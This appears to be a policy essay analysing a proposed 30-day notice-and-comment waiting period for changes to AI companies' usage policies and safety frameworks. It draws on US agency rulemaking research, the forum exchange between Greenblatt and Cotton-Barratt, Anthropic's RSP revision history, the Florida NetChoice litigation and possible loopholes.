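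Fan and Yao's software matched comments to only 5.6% of the 12,243 obligations. EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. Comments may not explain this difference, because a contested rule may both attract more comments and change more throughout. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, but the confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 2.87, so the true effect could be zero. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference. By the study's counts, at least 89% of the obligations EPA revised had drawn no comment that the software could match.

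EPA therefore seems to have made most of its revisions for other reasons. Fan and Yao suggest these include White House review, technical second thoughts, deadlines and pressure from lawsuits. An AI company could also have second thoughts, since these don't require a court, but they are less likely under the 30-day rule because it has no draft stage.

The kind of comment also affects whether an agency changes a rule. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that requests to clarify wording led to changes more than half the time, while requests to change the policy itself succeeded much less often. Agencies gave detailed answers to comments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response. Fan and Yao also cite Love, who followed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no matching change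 to the rule.

The result on clarifications would probably hold for a private company, because companies, like agencies, benefit from clear wording whether or not anyone can sue. It fits Anthropic's rewording of its AI research threshold in April 2026 after outside feedback. Companies would probably not give such detailed answers on legal questions, since agencies write those knowing a court may review them.

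### Whose comments count

Golden (1998) and the Yackees both found that businesses submit most of the comments on most rules. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues examined whether money also matters among the organizations that comment. They collected all 264,709 comments on rules implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of US financial regulation, and identified more than 6,000 organizations behind them.

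Wealthier organizations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to reuse text from their comments in the preamble, the explanation printed with a final rule. Organizations with more members did no better than smaller ones. The legal and technical skill in wealthier organizations' comments accounted for a large share of their advantage. Campaign donations and total lobbying spending explained little of it.

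In a rulemaking on debit card fees, small banks' representatives asked the Federal Reserve to require card networks to set separate rates for them. Fed officials met individually with several large banks but no small ones, and the Fed did not adopt the idea.

A preamble doesn't bind anyone, so reusing a commenter's text there is a weaker form of influence than changing the rule. Carpenter and colleagues also mention a contrary result from Rashin, who in 2020 examined thousands of comments on Securities and Exchange Commission rules and found no link between a commenter's resources and its success in changing policy.

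Courts may partly explain why skilled commenters do better. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of EPA rules in which regulated firms sent nearly all the detailed comments that the agency had to answer to satisfy a court. Groups representing the people the rules protected filed a few general comments and attended only a few of the hundreds of informal meetings. Most of the changes to the rules favored the firms. The 2026 dataset shows the same division of labor on a larger scale. Two-thirds of law firms' claims were about legal authority and 63% of industry's were about costs, while individuals commented on many subjects.

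Legal arguments would carry much less weight at an AI company, because nobody could take them to court. But the company would have a commercial reason to listen to its customers, as Anthropic did when it loosened its rules on political content in 2025. A comment period on usage policies could therefore create more pressure to loosen them than to tighten them. Comment periods might work better for safety frameworks, since most people who read those closely are researchers, who can write the kind of technical comments that agencies take seriously.

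A company could also ask its own model for objections, which would be quick and private. Spangher and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5, comment on 558 proposed rules and compared the results with human comments. Without added instructions or material, only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a point that a human commenter had made. About 5% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of the human ones, and most of the models agreed least with labor unions. Newer models may do better, but a company that relied on these would have heard less opposition than the public expressed.

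### Rules issued without notice

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has several times counted the rules that agencies issued without first proposing them. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (1998) found that about half of the 4,658 final actions published in 1997 had no prior proposal. Most of those were administrative or technical, but they included 11 of the year's 61 major rules, meaning rules with large economic effects. A later GAO report found that agencies skipped the proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules from 2003 to 2010.

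The latest figure, from GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), is lower. Agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules (11%) without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. GAO counted only rules that agencies had labeled "interim final" or "direct final", so the drop doesn't show that agencies became more careful.

An interim final rule takes effect before the agency takes comments. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules that GAO reviewed. They called notice contrary to the public interest in 75 of these cases, impracticable in 53 and unnecessary in 13, often giving more than one reason. The Covid-19 pandemic accounts for much of the total. In the years before it, agencies issued three to ten major rules a year without notice, then 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. Thirty of the pandemic rules set up a loan program for small businesses, and Congress had told the agency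 to skip notice for those.

Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim final rules and received them on 109. But they never issued a final rule for 64 of the 116, and the final rule is where an agency normally responds to comments. When they did issue one, they nearly always discussed the comments. The emergency clause in the 30-day rule has a similar weakness, because it doesn't require the company to take comments or revisit the change later.

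These figures come from agencies that a court can overrule if their good cause is weak, which presumably discourages some of them from claiming it. A company would judge its own emergencies, so it might use the exception more often and abuse it more easily. But agencies often call notice impracticable because Congress has set a deadline, and AI companies seldom face such deadlines, so they might need the exception less often.

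Direct final rules are the government procedure most similar to the 30-day rule. The agency publishes the final text with an effective date and accepts comments in the meantime. If it receives an adverse comment, it must withdraw the rule and either start again with an ordinary proposal or give up. None of the 12 that GAO reviewed was withdrawn, but agencies are supposed to use this method only for uncontroversial changes. Under the 30-day rule, a company could make a change that everyone opposed, because no comment would force it to withdraw the change.

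Since 2025 the White House has pushed agencies to skip notice when they repeal rules. An executive order that February told agencies to identify regulations that might be unlawful and to prioritize changing or repealing them. In April a presidential memorandum directed agencies to complete such repeals without notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it. In October a White House budget office memo addressed how to speed up review of deregulatory actions and when notice is needed. GAO reported in August 2026 that the longer-term effect on agency practice was not yet known.

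Repealing a rule is the government's equivalent of loosening a company policy. Presidents can press agencies to skip notice and comment under an exception meant for unusual cases, but anyone the repeal harms can still ask a judge whether the exception applies. There would be no such check on a company's edit.

### Ossification

Critics mainly object that the procedure slows agencies until they stop making rules. Scholars call this "ossification", the medical word for tissue turning to bone. Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, introduced the term at a conference in 1990, and the law professor Thomas McGarity developed the idea in a 1992 article.

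McGarity and others mainly blamed the courts. In the 1970s the federal appeals court in Washington began to take a "hard look" at rules, requiring agencies to explain their decisions in detail, justify any break with past policy and consider alternatives. The law professor Richard Pierce argued that an agency that expected five to ten years of work, and then only a 50% chance of winning in court, would seldom start writing a rule. Critics predicted that agencies would issue fewer rules, abandon more of their proposals, take longer to finish the rest and turn to informal guidance instead.

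Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked these predictions against the Interior Department's notice-and-comment rules from 1950 to 1990. They found 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules, and compared the years before and after the mid-1970s.

| Interior Department | Through 1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Almost 89% | Almost 88% |
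| Completed rules finished within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Completed rules finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Rules took longer in the second period, as the critics had predicted. But the department's average annual output rose by more than 50%, and fewer than 1% of its rules took five years or more. The Yackees found no shift toward informal policymaking when they counted press releases, secretarial orders and regulations issued without comment. They also cite Connor Raso's study of five agencies from 1996 to 2006, which found that the agencies issued an average of only 0.08 significant guidance documents for every formal rule.

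The Interior Department finished almost nine in ten of the rules it proposed, so public objections rarely stopped a plan after the department published it. The department may have held back proposals it expected to lose, but the data can't show whether it did.

Other studies mostly find that procedure has not stopped agencies from making rules. Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used data on federal agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, at least early on. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. William Jordan studied 61 sets of rules that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995, and found only five cases in which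 the agency failed to recover most of what it had wanted.

The evidence from the states is more divided. Yackee and Yackee (2024) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders for *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, and the answers suggested that state agencies issue many rules quickly. *Rulemaking Speed in the US States* used records of more than 250,000 rules from 1993 to 2009 and found longer delays in states where the legislature and governor had strong oversight powers. I give the second result more weight on speed because it rests on records rather than officials' impressions.

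Pierce disagreed in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, arguing that the right test is whether agencies meet the deadlines Congress sets, which they rarely do. He also pointed to the many specialists who say slow rulemaking causes serious problems. The Yackees acknowledge another gap in their work, because they measured time from the published proposal and missed the months or years an agency may spend preparing it.

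Most of the burden in this debate comes from preparing for lawsuits, which an AI company wouldn't have to do under a notice rule that courts don't enforce. It would still have to wait 30 days and answer comments. The more realistic worry is that the company could avoid the rule by using a private contract instead of editing its policy. An agency, by contrast, can't easily replace a rule with guidance, because guidance isn't legally binding on the public.

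### Courts, legislators and written reasons

Scholars have proposed several explanations for why notice and comment might restrain an agency, one of which is that comments build a record. If an agency ignores submitted data that contradict a rule, a court can find the rule arbitrary and set it aside. This restraint depends entirely on judicial review. Explicit threats to sue are uncommon, judging by Libgober and Rashin's finding, cited by Fan and Yao, that most comments on high-stakes financial rules simply gave information. But an agency's lawyers know a suit is possible even if no one threatens one. A record of comments on an AI company's policy would be useful to reporters, and perhaps to a state attorney general, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to undo a change to the policy.

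Notice also alerts politicians. In a 1989 article that the Yackees quote, McCubbins and colleagues argued that procedure makes an agency "move slowly and publicly", so politicians can step in before a change is made. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that coalitions had more success when they mobilized more members of Congress, but legislators tended to side with business-led coalitions rather than the public interest groups that run most such campaigns. Lobbyists also use the time before a rule is final. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that more lobbying during White House review was associated with larger changes, and that the process tended to favor business.

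This mechanism doesn't need a court, so some of it should work for companies. Three senators wrote to Google 15 days after it removed its weapons pledge, which would have been halfway through a 30-day notice period. But Congress has less power over Google than over an agency, whose budget it can cut and whose powers it can rewrite. Senators can ask a company questions and threaten new laws, but this pressure takes much longer than 30 days to constrain the company.

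The last mechanism is that an agency has to give reasons it can be held to. Interior's records suggest that this came mostly from the courts. When the National Park Service adopted a rule in 1959, it said in one sentence that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without saying what they were. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in a Washington park. In both years, Section 553 required agencies to consider comments and state a rule's basis. The biggest difference was that by 1986 judges would check whether agencies had done so, although presidents had also begun to demand more analysis.

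If nobody checked its answers, an AI company that had to respond publicly to comments could comply by publishing something close to the 1959 sentence. SB 53 gives California some power to check the reasons for changes to safety frameworks. For usage policies, readers would have to judge the reasons themselves, and poor reasons would hurt only the company's credibility.

Interior also shows that an organization can adopt notice and comment when the law doesn't require it. Section 553 exempts matters of public property, and the department, which manages vast federal lands, considered most of its rules exempt. In 1950 it published only nine proposals. In 1954 the American Bar Association called on the department to follow the Act. In 1958 Interior adopted a policy of giving notice whenever feasible, and it kept the policy even after an appeals court agreed in 1960 that it was exempt. By the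 late 1960s it was publishing at least 70 proposals a year.

The Interior Department did not want the law to make notice compulsory. In 1967 its under secretary, Charles Luce, warned Congress that such a requirement could expose informal policymaking to "interminable delays". By 1971 a federal commission had recommended the requirement, and Interior responded by restating its voluntary policy more firmly. The Yackees read the restatement as an attempt to head off legislation. They also think the department could conceivably have bound itself legally to follow the policy by announcing it.

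## Arguments over a waiting period for AI policies

The Interior Department kept giving notice of its rules even after an appeals court agreed that it didn't have to. In May 2025 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post, suggested that AI companies voluntarily adopt a similar practice.

### The forum exchange

The suggestion came at the end of a short argument about Anthropic's footnote on insiders. Ryan Greenblatt had criticized the footnote on May 23 in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a thread he had started the year before. Three days later Owen Cotton-Barratt, another forum member, replied that he wasn't sure it was wrong for a company to lower its bar at the last minute. He wrote that a company that understood the risks well ahead of time shouldn't need to, but that it may learn more as the key decision approaches, and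 a fair reading of what it learned could justify a lower bar.

Cotton-Barratt accepted that outsiders can't easily tell a fair revision from a biased one, and called this a major reason to prefer something other than voluntary policies. He still didn't want people to treat voluntary policies as binding, partly because that might delay binding rules. He thought the policies provide less assurance than people suppose, and valued them for showing how a company weighs the tradeoffs at a given moment.

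Greenblatt replied that a large part of the point of a safety policy is to let people comment on it in advance and press for a better one, and that if a company changes it at the last minute, people may not have time to understand the change and respond. He wanted people to expect that a company won't substantially weaken a policy just as it starts to apply. He didn't ask for a ban, and he accepted that a reasonable company will sometimes do so.

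Cotton-Barratt was "fairly sympathetic". He suggested that companies state in each policy what it is for and how they will update it, and perhaps set a public comment period before changes take effect. He thought even a short period could add some value.

The two men disagreed more about what a safety policy is than about comment periods. Cotton-Barratt saw it as a description of the company's current thinking. On that view, a waiting period makes the policy less accurate, because for a month the company has to publish and follow a rule it no longer believes in. If the policy is a promise, the wait gives other people time to hold the company to it.

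Many readers took Anthropic's policy as a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. A company that wants readers to treat its policy as a description can say so in the text.

### What a waiting period would allow

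Criticizing a policy in detail takes a lot of work. Greenblatt wrote that he has kept some concerns about AI companies to himself for this reason, and that other people probably do the same. If a change is already in force, a single critic has little reason to make the effort. If the company instead publishes a draft with a date attached, staff, customers and officials have the same text and the same deadline, so they can object together while the company can still back down easily.

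A waiting period would give employees a chance they don't have now to argue about a new rule while the old one still applies. Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches of the RSP anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients, and protects them from retaliation. But following an edited policy is not a breach if the board has approved the edit, so staff who think a new rule is reckless have nothing to report through that channel.

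Critics also give better feedback when they have more time. Two researchers at GovAI reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 of the RSP at first and became more positive as they studied it. On March 17, 2026, three weeks after the policy took effect, they updated their article to include Anthropic's new commitment to match rivals' safeguards where it can do so at a similar cost. If specialists need weeks to understand a rewrite, a 30-day wait doesn't seem excessive, and it may lead to fairer criticism of the company too.

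A waiting period would also stop a company from lowering a standard for a model it is already testing. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security for Claude Opus 4 had met only the new wording, though he acknowledged that temporary protections might have met the old wording and been too burdensome to keep up. With a waiting period, outsiders wouldn't have to guess whether a release depended on the new wording, because that wording wouldn't yet apply to a model due out in the following weeks.

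### Would 30 days be too slow?

Cotton-Barratt's point about learning leads to a practical objection. AI changes so fast that a company might often be stuck for a month with a rule it knows is wrong. Anthropic's RSP is a good test because the company published five versions of it between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The table uses the effective dates in Anthropic's changelog. The last column assumes that Anthropic published each version on its listed date but waited 30 days to apply it.

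| Version | Actual effective date | Days since the previous version | Effective date with a 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | 286 | March 26 |
| 3.1 | April 2 | 37 | May 2 |
| 3.2 | April 29 | 27 | May 29 |
| 3.3 | May 26 | 27 | June 25 |
| 3.4 | July 8 | 43 | August 7 |

Two of the four gaps between these versions were shorter than 30 days, so some waiting periods would have overlapped. Anthropic would have published version 3.2 three days before version 3.1 took effect, and version 3.3 three days before version 3.2 did. During those overlaps, readers would have had to track one policy in force and two pending. That is untidy, but the versions would still have taken effect in order.

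A stricter rule could require the company to finish one waiting period before starting another. Version 3.2 would then have taken effect on June 1, three days later than in the table, and version 3.3 on July 1, six days later. The date for version 3.4 would not have changed. Even under this rule, no version would have taken effect more than 36 days after Anthropic was ready to publish it.

Most of the changes could have waited a month without obvious harm. In version 3.2, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. It could have let the Trust use that power informally in the meantime. The July version is a harder case because a waiting period would have caused a real, though brief, problem. Anthropic wrote that some information in its Risk Reports had become too sensitive to share with all regular-clearance staff. Under a waiting period, it would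 have had to either share any full report it completed before August 7 with all of those staff or hold the report back.

Anthropic also made some of the quick revisions to fix the policy's own wording. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, when it said that more issues had come up in discussion and that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A comment period on the February draft might have made one or two of the later versions unnecessary. Some of those discussions may have been internal, though, in which case public comments would have helped less.

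Karnofsky wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that he had been pushing for the largest change for about a year. Waiting another 30 days would have made little difference to the company's deliberations, but it would have given outsiders their first chance to comment on the text before it took effect.

Anthropic has since given longer notice of a policy it hasn't written yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company's October 19 roadmap announced a new policy on the pace of AI development, with a target date 88 days away. The company didn't release a draft.

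These five versions are weak evidence about other policies. Much of the current RSP concerns reports and reviews, which a company can usually postpone. Each day of following an outdated rule would hurt a company more if it had strict rules about which models it may train.

### Competition

A company that has to wait to change its policy could lose ground to rivals that don't. GovAI agrees with Anthropic that this collective action problem is real. But a company can write an exit clause into its policy in advance, so it doesn't need to edit the policy when a rival behaves badly.

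The first version of Anthropic's old policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception became much wider in about a year, so a notice rule should also cover changes to exceptions.

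A leading company can also accept some delay, as Anthropic did with the November pause in releases that Eadicicco reported. The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose when to pause, while a notice rule would apply even when the company least wanted to wait. If the law made every large developer wait, the competitive disadvantage would mostly disappear, but a company that adopted the rule alone would still face it.

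### Weaker and vaguer promises

A company may promise less if its promises are harder to take back. Anthropic gave a related problem as one of its reasons for replacing the old RSP. Once a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company had to add very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. GovAI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it won't follow.

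A waiting period makes promises much less burdensome for a company than a duty to pause would. It affects the company only if it later loosens a promise, and then the company must wait a month and answer comments. Companies also write vague policies even where no notice rule applies. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic stopped listing the controls it would require for more capable models because it had found such lists "overly rigid", and asked instead for a strong argument that the risk was low.

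The objection is more serious for promises that a company isn't sure it can keep, because it expects to revise them. Anthropic can already list such promises as non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet it. A notice rule could exempt labeled goals, as long as relabeling a commitment as a goal counted as a loosening edit.

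### Free speech

If a government required the wait, companies could challenge it under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel or restrict speech. Florida passed a similar requirement in 2021. Its law, SB 7072, required large social media platforms to tell users about rule changes before making them, and barred platforms from changing their rules more than once every 30 days. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, and another industry group sued.

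In 2022 a federal appeals court kept a block on the provisions of Florida's law that probably violated the First Amendment and lifted it from the others, according to Justia's summary of *NetChoice, LLC, et al. v. Attorney General, State of Florida, et al* (2022). The court left the 30-day limit on changes blocked but lifted the block on the duty to tell users about changes.

The Supreme Court set this ruling aside in 2024 because the lower courts hadn't analyzed the challenge properly. In June 2026 the trial judge denied both sides' requests for a ruling without a trial, so the case is still open. The judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) that remarks by the governor and legislators show "rather clearly" that the law is viewpoint-based.

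The appeals court's distinction would help a law that only required companies to publish changes early. A mandatory waiting period would be easier to challenge, because the state would be making a company apply rules it had decided to drop. A legislature would have a better case than Florida if the requirement covered every edit and nobody could show that it was aimed at a viewpoint. Many AI usage rules, such as a ban on weapons design, also look more like terms of sale than like editorial decisions about whose posts to carry, although rules on political content are closer to the Florida case.

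A law requiring companies to explain their edits and answer comments might be harder to defend than one requiring them to publish the text, because a company would have to write something new about a disputed subject. A company that adopts the 30-day rule voluntarily avoids the constitutional question, because no government is forcing it to.

### When notice changes the decision

Whether a waiting period stops an edit depends on how much the company wants it. Suppose a company makes a loosening edit only if

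G > D + p × L

where G is what the company gains from the edit, D is the cost of the delay, p is the chance that opposition is effective, and L is the loss that effective opposition would cause, for example through lost customers, departing staff or new regulation. Without notice, D is zero and p is low, because critics are attacking a finished change. Notice raises both. It changes the company's decision only if the gain is larger than the expected cost without notice but smaller than the expected cost with it.

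All the numbers in this table are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Edit | Gain (G) | Delay cost (D) | Chance of effective opposition (p), without and with notice | Loss (L) | Expected cost without notice | Expected cost with notice | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop an inconvenient promise on testing | 3 | 0.5 | 5%, 20% | 20 | 1 | 4.5 | Edits without notice; keeps the promise with it |
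| Lift a ban to win a large contract | 100 | 5 | 5%, 30% | 100 | 5 | 35 | Edits either way |
| Ease a standard eight days before a launch | 20 | 19 | 5%, 15% | 40 | 2 | 25 | Edits without notice; meets the old standard with it |
| Ease the same standard six weeks before the launch | 20 | 0 | 5%, 15% | 40 | 2 | 6 | Edits either way |

In the first case, notice works if it raises the chance of effective opposition above 12.5%. In the contract case, that chance would have to reach 95%, which critics could hardly ever achieve. A 30-day rule is therefore more likely to stop small changes made for convenience than major changes of strategy.

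In the third case, the delay alone would change the decision, because the company would lose weeks of sales. But if it announced the edit six weeks before the launch, it would lose no sales. The rule would discourage last-minute edits and have little effect on early ones, which is close to what Greenblatt asked for.

Notice can also make it easier for a company to back down, since withdrawing a proposal is less embarrassing than reversing a policy. If notice cut the loss in the first case from 20 to 10, the expected loss would fall to 2.5, below the gain of 3, so the company would announce the edit after all. Opposition would still have a 20% chance of succeeding. Some of the effect of a notice rule would therefore show up as withdrawn proposals, but nobody could count the edits that companies never proposed.

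The formula leaves out the company's other options. In the first case, suppose the company could grant one customer a private exception at a cost of 2, which is less than both the gain and the cost of a public edit. The company would then grant the exception and keep the promise on its website.

### Ways around the rule

A company can avoid editing a policy by reinterpreting the existing text. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy named for testing a model's autonomy, without changing the policy. It later disclosed that the text was ambiguous and could be read as requiring a policy update. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, and said it intended to clarify such ambiguities proactively. Under its current Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and the company doesn't promise to publish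 them.

OpenAI's disputed interpretation of its rule on misalignment safeguards raised the same problem in 2026. One remedy is to log every significant interpretation next to the policy. If an interpretation is looser than a reasonable outsider's, the company should have to treat it as an edit that loosens the policy.

Exceptions and private contracts are harder to detect because no public text changes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for reviewing major contracts for consistency with the RSP. This review could catch a conflict, but the public wouldn't hear about it.

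Companies can also put promises in a second document with looser rules. In the RSP's table of planned safeguards, the column for Anthropic's own plans only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, including in the Roadmap, which the company describes as subject to change. Anthropic does keep a good record of Roadmap goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". One was a goal to find jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons filters, with a target date of January 1, 2027. The company completed it on October 6 and removed it from the Roadmap on October 19.

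A log like this helps readers after a change but gives them no advance notice. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave its staff a new version of its policy on reporting RSP breaches, but did not publish it until March 24. That update expanded the reporting channels, so the delay probably did no harm, but an edit that loosened the policy could be published late in the same way. The remedy is to require notice for changes to a commitment, whichever document contains it. Moving a commitment from a binding policy to a list of goals would then count as deleting it.

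A company could most easily get around the rule by calling a change minor. Anthropic called the changes in versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1 of the RSP minor, including the 2025 footnote on insiders. A notice rule could exempt only spelling and formatting, and require a redline for everything else. Someone other than the drafter should also check how the company classifies its edits. Anthropic already promises to commission an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year, and a notice clause could be one of those commitments.

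### Redesigning the wait

The 30-day rule treats all substantive edits alike, but the case for delay is much stronger when a company loosens a safety framework than when it tightens one. A rule limited to loosening edits would have let Anthropic adopt version 3.2 immediately. With a mixed update like version 3.4, the company could put the new duty to disclose redactions into effect at once and delay the narrower sharing of reports. When a company says it is only clarifying an ambiguous rule, the wait should apply if any reasonable reading of the old text was stricter than the new text.

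Usage policies need a different arrangement. A sudden new ban can break a customer's product, so customers need time to adjust before most stricter rules take effect, but a company also needs to be able to ban a dangerous misuse the same day.

A freeze during a model's assessment would address the problem with Claude Opus 4 more directly than a waiting period of a fixed number of days. Once testing began, the company could tighten its standards for that model but not loosen them. Greenblatt warned that it would be especially bad for a company to delay its evaluations until a weaker standard took effect, and a freeze that began with the evaluations would encourage that delay. A freeze that began with training would be harder to evade.

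Large developers may be assessing some model almost all the time, so a strict freeze on policy changes during assessments could leave them no opportunity to make any. They could instead publish results under both the old and the new standard. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds before its August 2026 report and explained both changes there. If the report had also stated, for each threshold, whether any model would have crossed the old version, readers could have seen whether the edits affected the outcome. This would usually take little extra work, because a company could apply both versions to much of the same evidence.

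Emergency exceptions should expire, because the 30-day rule as written lets an emergency edit stay in place indefinitely. Such an edit could lapse after 60 days unless the company had given ordinary notice by then, and the company shouldn't be able to renew it on the same grounds.

Requiring companies to disclose waivers would cover much of what a rule that applies only to edits misses. Anthropic's RSP has a partial version of this requirement. The company must track and report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, generally in the next report, which could be up to six months later. A stronger duty would set a deadline of a few days and require the company to name the rule it had relaxed. It would also have to cover breaches that executives know about and tolerate, as the SEC's rule on ethics codes does.

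Even if companies had to disclose waivers promptly, a waiver would still be more attractive than an edit because it could take effect immediately. A limit on repeated use would reduce that advantage. A company that waived the same rule several times, or indefinitely, would have to propose the change publicly and wait 30 days, as it would for an edit.
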